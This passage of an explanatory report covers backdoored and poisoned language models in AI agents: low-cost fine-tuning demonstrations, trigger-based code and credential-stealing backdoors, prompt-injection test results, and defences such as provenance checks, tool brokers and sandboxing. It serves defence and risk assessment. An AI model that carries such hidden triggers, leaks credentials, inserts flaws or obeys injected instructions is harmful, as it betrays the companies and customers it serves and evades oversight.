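Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the code-security company Semgrep, carried out a simpler test in July 2026. According to Digital Trends, which drew on a report in The Register, she first fine-tuned an open-weight model to swap JavaScript coding conventions even when instructed not to. When that worked, she used ten poisoned examples to make the model write code with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. This took about an hour and cost under $100.

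Ten examples is far fewer than the 100 or 1,000 that the leaking agents in the laboratory needed. But Paxton-Fear's model only had to write insecure code, while those agents had to recognise a trigger, call a tool with the right address and then continue their work. Their success rates also can't be compared, because the model was reported to write such code "reliably" but no rate was given.

Digital Trends calls the result a backdoor without describing a trigger. *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, a French article about the test, describes hidden behaviours that activate only in specific conditions, but presents them as a general feature of the technique. The difference matters to a company because reviewers have many chances to catch a model that writes insecure code on every request, but if it does so only for one customer's project, everyone else's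 reviews will find nothing.

Paxton-Fear found that larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. This agrees with the result from the simulated shop, where the smallest agent learned to leak less reliably than the others.

### One backdoor in five models

Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, published by the security company AISLE, describes a more detailed test. It involved fine-tuning an adapter for each of five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. The models were trained to repair security flaws in source code, and to also insert an extra line when the code belonged to the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. In this test, the extra line was a harmless marker. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours, and the computing cost about $30.

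The trigger was a concept, not a fixed phrase, so the models had to recognise kernel code from cues such as file names and programming style. To keep them from reacting to similar code, Mada included training examples of the same flaws in other operating systems and programs, without the extra line. In most runs, 802 of the 2,500 training examples contained the marker, so the method suits a malicious provider better than a supplier of traces.

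Mada tested each model on 613 repairs to kernel code and 328 other repairs. All five models inserted the marker in every kernel repair and in none of the others, and they still fixed the original flaw each time. The largest model has 117 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion for the largest agents in the fine-tuning experiments.

These rates come from the company that built the models, and nobody else has confirmed them. Although there were no false triggers in 328 repairs, the actual rate could still be as high as about 0.9 per cent. For an agent that handles 2,000 tasks a day, that would mean up to 18 unprompted actions daily.

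In 463 of the kernel tests, Mada used files that the models had not seen in training, but there were only four such files, each from a different part of the kernel. These do not seem enough to support the further claim that the result held for unseen files in all nine parts. The two published examples are functions of only a few lines, and the models might make more mistakes when the repair is to a long file.

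Mada argues that a reviewer who asks only whether the original flaw is gone would approve the repair. However, a reviewer who read every changed line would notice the harmless marker. A real attacker would want to insert a subtle flaw that looks like normal code, which is harder. Mada says that models could learn to do this but did not test it. Each test also asked for a single edit, so it shows less than the Codex demonstration about how an agent behaves over a long task.

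### Other demonstrations

Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes another fine-tuned Qwen model that directs its harness to collect passwords and other credentials. Its trigger is an everyday office request. An attacker using such a trigger would never have to contact the victim, because an employee would eventually activate the backdoor. A company would also have a better chance of finding the backdoor in a trial if its testers made the same request and watched the tool calls.

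The example company in that demonstration hosts the model on its own computers for privacy, but self-hosting does not remove a behaviour already in the weights.

*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes a model that acts as though its system prompt had an extra, hidden sentence. For example, it adds a malicious script when it writes a web page. Training it took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one GPU.

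In *Trained to betray* (November 2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues on Microsoft's security staff discuss how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's program.

Every practitioner who gave a price or a time gave a figure that one person with a modest budget could manage, so the cost of training probably isn't what stops attackers. But the practitioners ran the models themselves and never had to persuade a company to install one and connect it to something valuable.

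### Confirmed malware in AI products

Attackers have used model repositories to spread ordinary malware for years. Matsuoka cites a report by the software-security company JFrog of about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, one of which opened a remote connection to the victim's computer as soon as a program loaded the file. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a larger JFrog count of 400 models with malicious code among more than a million.

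Both counts belong at Level C, Matsuoka's grade for confirmed incidents, but neither measures learned backdoors. Trend Micro gives its figure in the introduction to an article on backdoored models, so readers could easily mistake it for a count of those models.

Add-ons for agents have had the same problem. Matsuoka describes a study of 98,380 public "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that give an agent a new ability. Researchers screened the skills automatically, ran those the screening flagged as suspicious and had experts review the results. They confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 630, and attributed 54 per cent of these to a single actor who imitated known brands. The registries removed all 157. The true number may be higher, because the researchers ran only the flagged skills.

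A malicious imitation of the extension for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reached developers on 29 October 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that the security company Phorion found it on Open VSX, a marketplace for code-editor extensions. As soon as the editor loaded it, the extension tried to give the attacker a permanent way to log in to the computer. It also sent the attacker the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like passwords or access keys, which would help the attacker choose the most valuable victims.

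The maker of Cursor, an editor that uses this marketplace, said the malicious version was available for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 of its users. The login didn't work on many Macs because of a mistake in the attacker's code. The company said it had no evidence of tampering with the official version, and that Anthropic had not developed the malicious one.

The backdoor in this incident was a hidden login on the developer's computer, and the language model behind Claude Code had no part in it. An affected company would need to remove the extension and the planted login, but would not need to replace the model.

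Miasma, a worm (a program that copies itself between systems), involved AI tools more directly. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports that 73 of Microsoft's GitHub repositories went out of service within 105 seconds on 5 June 2026, after a developer opened a contaminated project folder. Earlier versions of the worm had activated when a developer installed a package. Opening a folder was enough to activate Miasma, because code editors and coding agents such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI then launched it.

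As in the earlier attack on Nx, the attackers exploited permissions the tools already had. None of these incidents required altering a model's weights.

### Released models that behave suspiciously

Some models write worse code when a request mentions certain topics, which could look like a backdoor's trigger even without any evidence that somebody planted a backdoor. In November 2025 CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, was up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with serious security flaws when the request mentioned a subject that the Chinese government considers sensitive.

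The finding does not show that DeepSeek intended the model to write insecure code. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained it to do so, and suggested that the effect was an accidental result of training it to follow political rules. An increase of half is also small compared with the effect of laboratory backdoors, where the trigger typically raises the attack rate from almost zero to almost 100%. An attacker who wanted flaws in a particular customer's code would probably want a more reliable method.

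Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that harmless training failures can also produce behaviour that seems normal in most cases but changes under specific conditions. Developers also create such behaviour on purpose. Many models, for example, refuse requests about hacking. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that users may disagree about whether a behaviour is poisoning or alignment.

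A US government test of DeepSeek's model is also easy to misread. In the test, summarised by Matsuoka, NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation gave agents tasks containing hostile instructions and recorded how often the agents tried to obey those instructions.

| Model | Tried to send out credentials | Tried to send phishing messages | Tried to download or run malware |
|---|---|---|---|
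| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 37% | 48% | 49% |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 27% | 48% | 28% |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, average | 4% | 3% | 4% |

The hostile instruction was in the material the agent read, so the test measured resistance to prompt injection. OpenAI's open-weight model did about as badly as DeepSeek's on one of the three actions, so the developer's country is a poor explanation. The figures also count attempts that the tools blocked. These results are a good reason to restrict what an agent built on either model can do, but they are not evidence of a backdoor.

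Both sets of results fit Level B (insecure behaviour without proof of intent). A claim that DeepSeek planted the behaviour would be only a Level D hypothesis.

### What nobody has found

Public hubs host deliberately altered models. Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded two from Hugging Face that were openly labeled as backdoored in their names. PoisonGPT, a model that looked like a well-known one but gave false information, was a demonstration that somebody can distribute an altered model. Mada cites it as proof that such attacks have "already happened in the wild", but it isn't a case of an attacker harming a company with one.

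Several organisations have reported finding no malicious cases, but their statements differ in scope. In July 2026, Semgrep wrote that there was no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned widely used open-source models. This statement doesn't cover obscure models, closed models or incidents that victims have kept secret. It might well not cover a support agent that one vendor fine-tuned and sold to 300 retailers.

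Microsoft had not seen attackers use Lazarus, one method of editing a model's weights, according to Help Net Security. Attackers could have edited weights in another way.

Matsuoka found no public case of his complete scenario in the evidence he reviewed up to 5 August 2026. The scenario requires a dormant rule that survives until something activates it, agents with the authority to damage important targets, a way of reaching many agents, and a failure to contain or repair the damage. A backdoored support agent that quietly leaked one retailer's customer records would meet only some of these conditions, so the finding does not show that no backdoored model exists or that nobody has used one.

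Attackers could also try to plant backdoors by breaking into the hubs themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face. Matsuoka reports that Hugging Face's investigators checked the public models, datasets and software packages and found that the intruders had not published anything through them.

### Why the record is so thin

One likely reason is that attackers have easier ways to get what they want. Suppose one attacker persuades 5,000 people to install a malicious extension and another persuades 5,000 to download a backdoored model. The extension's code can run on nearly all of the first group's computers. If a tenth of the second group connect the model to tools, half of those have credentials it can reach, and the trigger appears for a fifth of the remainder, the second attacker gets credentials from 50 people. These shares are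 invented, but the extension doesn't depend on any of them.

This explanation fits a thief who wants quick results better than a patient attacker with a particular target, such as the intruders at SolarWinds. Security companies can find a malicious extension within hours, while a backdoor in a model's weights might go undetected for a year. An attacker who values secrecy could reasonably accept far fewer victims.

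The long list of ordinary malware is also weak evidence that learned backdoors are rarer. Companies have good tools for finding malicious programs but no comparably reliable tool for finding learned backdoors, so the public record would contain far more malware even if both were equally common.

Backdoors may therefore be in use without anyone having recognised one. A retailer that discovered a leak would probably look for a hostile ticket or a stolen password first, since either could have caused it. If it then changed the password, replaced the agent and deleted the old checkpoint, it would destroy the evidence that could have linked the leak to the weights.

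But a large number of backdoors would be difficult to hide. If each one had a 5 per cent chance that somebody would notice it and publicly trace it to the weights, 60 backdoors would give a 95 per cent chance of at least one confirmed case. If each had a 1 per cent chance, it would take about 300 for the same chance of a confirmed case. The absence of cases is therefore weak evidence about whether a few dozen exist, but it would be surprising if careless attackers had released thousands. Some of those backdoors would have leaked on normal requests, as some models in the fine-tuning experiments did more than 10 per cent of the time.

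Or perhaps few attackers have tried to plant backdoors in agents. Companies have only recently given large numbers of agents the access that would make a backdoor worthwhile, and some of the simplest methods date from 2026. This overlaps with the first explanation, because attackers are less likely to try a new method while the old ones still work.

Sceptics can fairly say that the public case for worrying about backdoors rests on demonstrations, many of them from companies with something to sell. AISLE ends its article by offering its own product to companies that run models in-house. *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, from flyingpenguin, objects to the idea that nobody can audit a model because nobody can read its weights. It argues that the real problem is integrity, and that the remedies are a verified history of the model, reproducible training, and a way to detect tampering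 with the file.

The commercial interest is a reason to seek independent tests, but academic researchers with no such product to sell have obtained similar results. The proposed remedies would expose someone who swapped or edited a file but would do less about poisoned traces. Few vendors offer this kind of record, so even if it is useful in principle, it can't explain the lack of cases so far.

The easier routes seem to be the best-supported explanation for ordinary crime, because criminals are confirmed to have used them. There is much less evidence about skilled attackers who choose their victims carefully. They would have the most to gain from an undetected backdoor and be the least likely to appear in public incident reports.

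### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Investigators could learn more from past leaks if companies kept the exact checkpoint and the agent's full context. They could run that context through the suspect model and a clean model of similar ability. If both leaked, the likely cause would be a hostile instruction in the context. If only the suspect model leaked, investigators would have a reason to examine its weights, though the model might just be easier to deceive, as the NIST results show. They could then remove anything that looked like an instruction from the context and rerun the suspect model. If it still leaked, the leak would be much harder to explain without a backdoor.

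If investigators did this for 100 leaks chosen at random and traced none to the weights, backdoors would probably account for no more than about 3 per cent of the leaks that companies discover. That estimate wouldn't cover undiscovered leaks.

If a scanner became reliable enough, a public hub could run it on several years of uploads. The results could help distinguish between the explanations, which predict different outcomes. The explanations also predict different behavior from attackers if marketplaces and hubs became much better at stopping ordinary malware.

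| Main explanation | Backdoors in old uploads | Effect of stopping ordinary malware |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers have cheaper routes | Few | More attackers turn to weights |
| Backdoors go unnoticed | Many, including some from years ago | Little change |
| Few people have tried, for lack of interest or skill | Few | Little change at first |

Scanning public uploads would still miss models that a vendor sells privately, including most finished support agents. Investigators would need to get the weights of those models from the vendors or their customers.

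## What a company can do before and after it deploys an agent

No available test can show the retailer that its support agent is free of a backdoor. But the retailer can check where the model came from before installing it, and then limit what the agent can do in case those checks missed something. The origin checks are mostly recommendations. Researchers have tested some of the limits, though usually against prompt injection rather than altered weights.

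### Provenance before behaviour

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models. In *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, Scovetta (2026) describes it as a shared classification of risks, with evaluations and controls. The guidance covers 30 types of risk in five categories, from cybersecurity to bias, according to Help Net Security. Later papers in the series will cover the systems built around a model, so this one is less useful on permissions and tools.

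Its main rule for tampered models is to "establish provenance before behavior", because a behavioural test applies only to the file tested. If the retailer tests one checkpoint for three weeks and then downloads a different one under the same name, it has learned nothing about the model it runs. It should first verify the signature and record the hash, then test that exact file, and deploy only a file with the same hash. These checks keep a swapped file from being deployed, but a file the vendor signed can still contain a backdoor.

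Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to record the integrity of any unsigned model as an open risk. Doing so doesn't block attacks, but it gives the security team a reason to insist on tighter permissions.

The rule works only if providers sign their models, and there seems to be no reliable figure for how many do. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, proposed a framework for model signing in September 2025 (CoSAI, 2025). NVIDIA signs each model in its NIM packages, which are ready-to-run bundles of a model and its software, and audits the code and weights before release. Microsoft was still working on signatures for Foundry, its platform for hosting models, in November 2026, according to the Russian news report *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026). It also planned to add provenance checks and a restriction to trusted publishers. If one of the largest platforms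 is still building these protections, companies probably encounter unsigned models often.

A developer's signature also covers only the file the developer released. When the support vendor fine-tunes the model, the weights change and the signature no longer matches, so the vendor has to sign the new version itself.

Behavioural tests come after these checks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench on 1 December 2026. This set of evaluations and training tools uses a risk classification that NVIDIA developed with Microsoft. The same classification is now part of a public index that tests models on both harmful and legitimate requests. These tests can help the retailer choose a model that resists known kinds of misuse, but they won't reveal a backdoor if they don't contain its trigger.

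### Comparing the agent with its declared base

After the Lazarus research, Microsoft advised comparing every checkpoint with the base model that the provider says it used. The retailer should download that base from its original developer, because a vendor that wanted to hide an edit could supply a base containing the same edit. The comparison can expose direct edits to the weights, but probably not a backdoor learned from poisoned traces.

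The retailer could also ask for the vendor's adapter as a separate file and load it onto its own copy of the base. Neither the vendor nor anyone who broke into its systems could then edit the base weights. The adapter itself could still contain a backdoor, like the ones that stole credentials in the experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues, but investigators would have a much smaller file to examine.

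Microsoft, quoted in ITPro, also recommends that hubs that distribute models scan every upload and tell users that a model that passes an audit may still be unsafe.

### What to ask the provider

The vendor knows things about the agent that nobody can work out from the weights. The retailer's leverage to get answers is greatest before it signs the contract.

| Question | How the answer helps | What remains uncertain |
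|---|---|---|
| Which exact base checkpoint did you use, and what is its hash? | The retailer can compare the models and look up later warnings | Whether the base was clean |
| Who recorded the traces, and which websites and tools could the teacher agent reach? | It shows which outsiders could have planted instructions | Whether any of them did |
| Which subcontractors supplied data or trained, compressed or hosted the model? | It shows who else could have altered the agent | Whether their staff and systems were trustworthy |
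| Who can change the traces and weights, and when do you sign the model? | Signing straight after training protects the file for longer | Changes made before signing |
| Do you keep the traces and every released checkpoint? | Investigators could examine them after a leak | Whether they would recognise a poisoned trace |
| How soon will you report a new version or a suspected compromise? | The retailer can repeat its checks or switch the agent off | Compromises that the vendor never notices |

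A vendor that keeps its base model secret for commercial reasons, as Intercom does, might still name it under a confidentiality agreement. The question about teachers matters because of environment poisoning, which a vendor can't prevent by vetting its employees and suppliers.

Chu has published a standard format for an agent's bill of materials and a program that checks whether a file follows it, but neither has been tested as a defence. Buyers could use the format to compare answers from several vendors, although a correctly formatted answer can still be false.

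### Limiting what the agent can do

Once the agent is running, Microsoft recommends giving it only the permissions it needs, running any code it writes in an isolated sandbox, restricting outbound traffic, and requiring human approval for high-impact tool calls, according to Help Net Security. Matsuoka recommends enforcing such limits with a tool broker, which is ordinary software outside the model that checks each tool call before allowing it. The broker applies fixed rules about the operation, destination, data and volume, which the model's output can't change.

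The courier requests show how a tool's design can limit what a backdoored agent leaks. If the support agent's tool can contact any web address, a backdoor can send a customer's record anywhere. The retailer could replace it with a tool that accepts only a 12-digit parcel number and have the harness build the request to the courier. A backdoored agent could still hide data in the number, but 12 digits can carry only about 40 bits, or five characters of text. A 200-character record would take 40 requests, and the attacker would need to see the courier's incoming traffic. If the broker also checks that the number belongs to the current customer's order, the agent can no longer use it to encode data.

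These rules stop actions outside the agent's permissions but not misuse within them. A backdoored agent that can issue refunds of up to £50 without approval could issue one whenever the trigger appears in its input. A cap of 20 such refunds a day would limit the loss to £1,000 a day.

Matsuoka also advises against letting any one agent freely read secrets and send data out. The retailer could have one agent read customer records and another handle couriers, with only a parcel number passing between them. This would work even if both agents ran the same backdoored model, because the second agent never receives the customer record.

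#### Isolation

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and network connections an agent can reach. Matsuoka describes a test called AgentWorm, in which a hostile message spread from agent to agent by changing their saved configuration. Sandboxing stopped the full chain of infection in every case, while a written warning to the agents only reduced the success rate from 65 to 37 per cent. A sandbox that blocks changes to the configuration should work equally well when the instruction comes from a backdoor in the model's weights instead of a message.

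Sandboxing may not be widely used. None of the 82 public configurations that AgentWorm could analyse had it enabled. A sandboxed agent can also still damage whatever is inside the sandbox.

#### Human approval

For the retailer, high-impact calls would include large refunds, changes of delivery address and any request to a new destination. The person approving a call needs to see its full contents, including the destination and the data. The agent's description isn't enough, because the agents that Pallakonda and colleagues trained never mentioned the credentials they were uploading. An attentive reviewer could stop a suspicious transfer, but might approve a fraudulent refund that looks like any other refund. Approval is commonly recommended, but none of the experiments on backdoored agents measured how many attacks a reviewer would catch.

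### Backups and a plan to replace the model

If an agent can change or delete records, an attacker may be able to use it to destroy them. Matsuoka recounts that in July 2025 an attacker inserted an instruction into an official release of Amazon's Q Developer extension that directed its coding agent to delete local files and cloud resources. Amazon concluded that a syntax error had kept the instruction from running. The attacker used stolen access to the extension and did not alter the model's weights, but a backdoored agent with the same permissions could attempt the same deletion without the error.

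Backups protect against this only if the agent can't reach them. Matsuoka recommends separate credentials for backups, older versions that nobody can overwrite, and at least one copy kept offline or administered separately. These measures let the retailer recover lost records but do nothing about stolen ones.

If the retailer suspects a backdoor, it shouldn't begin by reinstalling the model. Matsuoka's recommended order is to:

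1. revoke the agent's credentials, block outgoing traffic and make shared storage read-only;
2. preserve the logs and record hashes of the model, its template, its memory and its configuration;
3. rebuild each of these from a trusted source;
4. restore access gradually, after testing.

Replacing only the model can leave an agent compromised. Matsuoka reports that malware called Mini Shai-Hulud added commands to coding agents' settings in May 2026, and the agents ran those commands at the start of each session. Replacing the model would have left those settings unchanged.

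The retailer also needs a substitute agent that it has already tested on old tickets, preferably one built on a different base model, since an earlier version from the same vendor could have the same backdoor. Without a substitute, a three-week search for a new agent would leave staff with 42,000 tickets. This is a recommendation, like the rest of the recovery plan. Matsuoka proposes that companies test their plans with restarts, restored backups and attempts at reinfection.

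### Which combinations of controls are enough

Matsuoka worked out the smallest sets of controls that would prevent lasting damage across many agents. Suppose the retailer runs a copy of an agent in each of 40 shops. The copies can share notes, exchange messages and delete stock records. An attacker could reach all 40 in three ways.

| Route | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Planted before release | The hidden rule reaches many copies with the model (*R*ᵢ), and the trigger reaches them later (*R*ₜ) |
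| Planted after release | The hidden rule reaches many copies through shared memory or configuration (*R*ₛ), and the trigger reaches them later (*R*ₜ) |
| Spread between agents | Infected copies pass the attack to others (*R*ₚ) |

Every route also requires six shared conditions, which Matsuoka combines as *C*. A hidden rule must exist, survive until needed and meet its trigger. The agent must then have authority to act on something valuable, and the company must fail to contain or repair the damage. The outcome occurs only if

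$$
C\wedge\big[(R_i\wedge R_t)\vee(R_s\wedge R_t)\vee R_p\big]
$$

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". A cut set is a group of conditions whose removal makes this expression false. It is minimal if every member is necessary.

One minimal cut set is {*R*ₜ, *R*ₚ}. The retailer could remove *R*ₜ by holding back any message sent to many shops at once, so that a trigger can't reach all the copies and a rule planted before or after release stays dormant in most shops. It could remove *R*ₚ by stopping the copies from contacting one another, so that one infected copy can't pass the attack on. Both measures are needed because the attack could still spread between copies if the retailer blocked only mass messages, and a broadcast trigger could still activate every copy if it blocked only contact between them.

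The same expression shows why a scanner isn't enough. Even a perfect scan of the checkpoint removes only *R*ᵢ, and a clean model can later acquire a hostile rule from shared notes. A perfect prompt filter would remove *R*ₜ but leave the spread between agents, and real filters are far from perfect. Matsuoka cites a study by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers adapted to 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attackers got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although near-zero attack success had originally been reported for many of them. A date trigger would be even harder to block, because every copy can read the date without receiving a suspicious message.

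Removing any one of the six shared conditions blocks all three routes. For example, if the broker refuses every bulk deletion, the agents lack the authority to cause the damage, so the retailer doesn't need to know where the hidden rule is. Matsuoka's result depends on every action passing through the broker, including commands that run in the background.

The analysis treats each control as either working or not. If each control failed 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the combination {*R*ₜ, *R*ₚ} would work 81 per cent of the time, because it needs both of its controls. A broker and protected backups can each prevent lasting damage alone, so that pair would fail only 1 per cent of the time. Their failures might not be independent in practice, for example if one administrator's account controls both.

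### What the controls cost

Each permission the retailer removes also limits what the agent can do for customers. If 600 of its 2,000 daily tickets are about parcels, withdrawing the courier tool sends those 600 back to staff. The parcel-number tool keeps most of the benefit, but somebody has to build and maintain it.

Matsuoka reports that CaMeL, a system that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data, completed 67 per cent of AgentDojo tasks with its security guarantee in place. The protection did not cause all of the failures, since an unprotected agent would also fail some tasks. CaMeL guards against hostile data, so it may help less if the model that plans the work has a backdoor. Progent, another system that Matsuoka describes, checks each tool call against an external policy, which is closer to what the retailer needs. Somebody still has to write the policy, and staff may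 disable it or add broad exceptions if it blocks too much legitimate work.

Approvals lose their value when people have to give too many. With 6,000 tool calls a day and a leak every five days, a reviewer would see one harmful call in about 30,000. After weeks of harmless lookups, many people would approve calls without reading them. If the retailer requires approval for only the 60 riskiest calls a day, a reviewer who spends a minute on each needs an hour and has a reason to pay attention. The broker then has to apply fixed rules to all the other calls.

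The retailer could instead use a closed model hosted by its developer. This removes the risk of a malicious repackager, and such services often include the provider's safeguards and monitoring. But the retailer has to trust the provider's training, staff and security because it cannot scan the weights. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything*, an opinion article, notes that the provider usually also controls updates, whereas a downloaded checkpoint stays the same until the company changes it. A hosted model could therefore change after the retailer's trial. The retailer can keep its own tool broker in either case.

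### Who is responsible under current rules

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, places duties on providers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. These duties include technical documentation and a public summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. A company that modifies such a model can become a provider too, but its duties cover only the modification. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the usual threshold for becoming a provider this way at one third of the computing power used to train the original model.

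The support vendor would fall far below this threshold. If the base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens and the vendor fine-tunes it on 60 million, the vendor uses roughly 1/250,000 of the original computing power, which is more than 80,000 times less than the threshold. Computing power is also a poor measure of this risk, since a Lazarus edit needs hardly any.

The AI Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, which must resist data and model poisoning where appropriate. Those rules take effect later than those for general-purpose models, and an ordinary support agent would probably not count as high-risk.

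The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) applies to software sold as a product. Under the adopted timetable, manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027, including due diligence on third-party components and a software bill of materials. The Act would probably cover an agent that the retailer installs on its own machines, but it may not cover a purely hosted service. Its definition of a vulnerability seems broad enough to include a backdoor in the weights. It is less clear whether the bill of materials must list the weights, because the Act defines software as computer code.

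Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the retailer remains responsible for its customers' data when a vendor's agent leaks it. The retailer must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning about the breach.

NIST and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, both offer voluntary guidance. NIST's 2024 practices for developing generative AI securely include checking the origin and integrity of models and training data. OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications has separate entries for supply chains, poisoning and excessive agency, which means giving an agent more power than it needs. The research organisation RAND recommends isolating stored weights from outside access, which would make it harder for an intruder to edit a finished model at the vendor or the retailer. RAND links this measure to OWASP's category for AI supply-chain attacks.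 The retailer can make any of these recommendations binding on the vendor by writing them into the contract, along with a deadline for reporting a compromised dataset or checkpoint.
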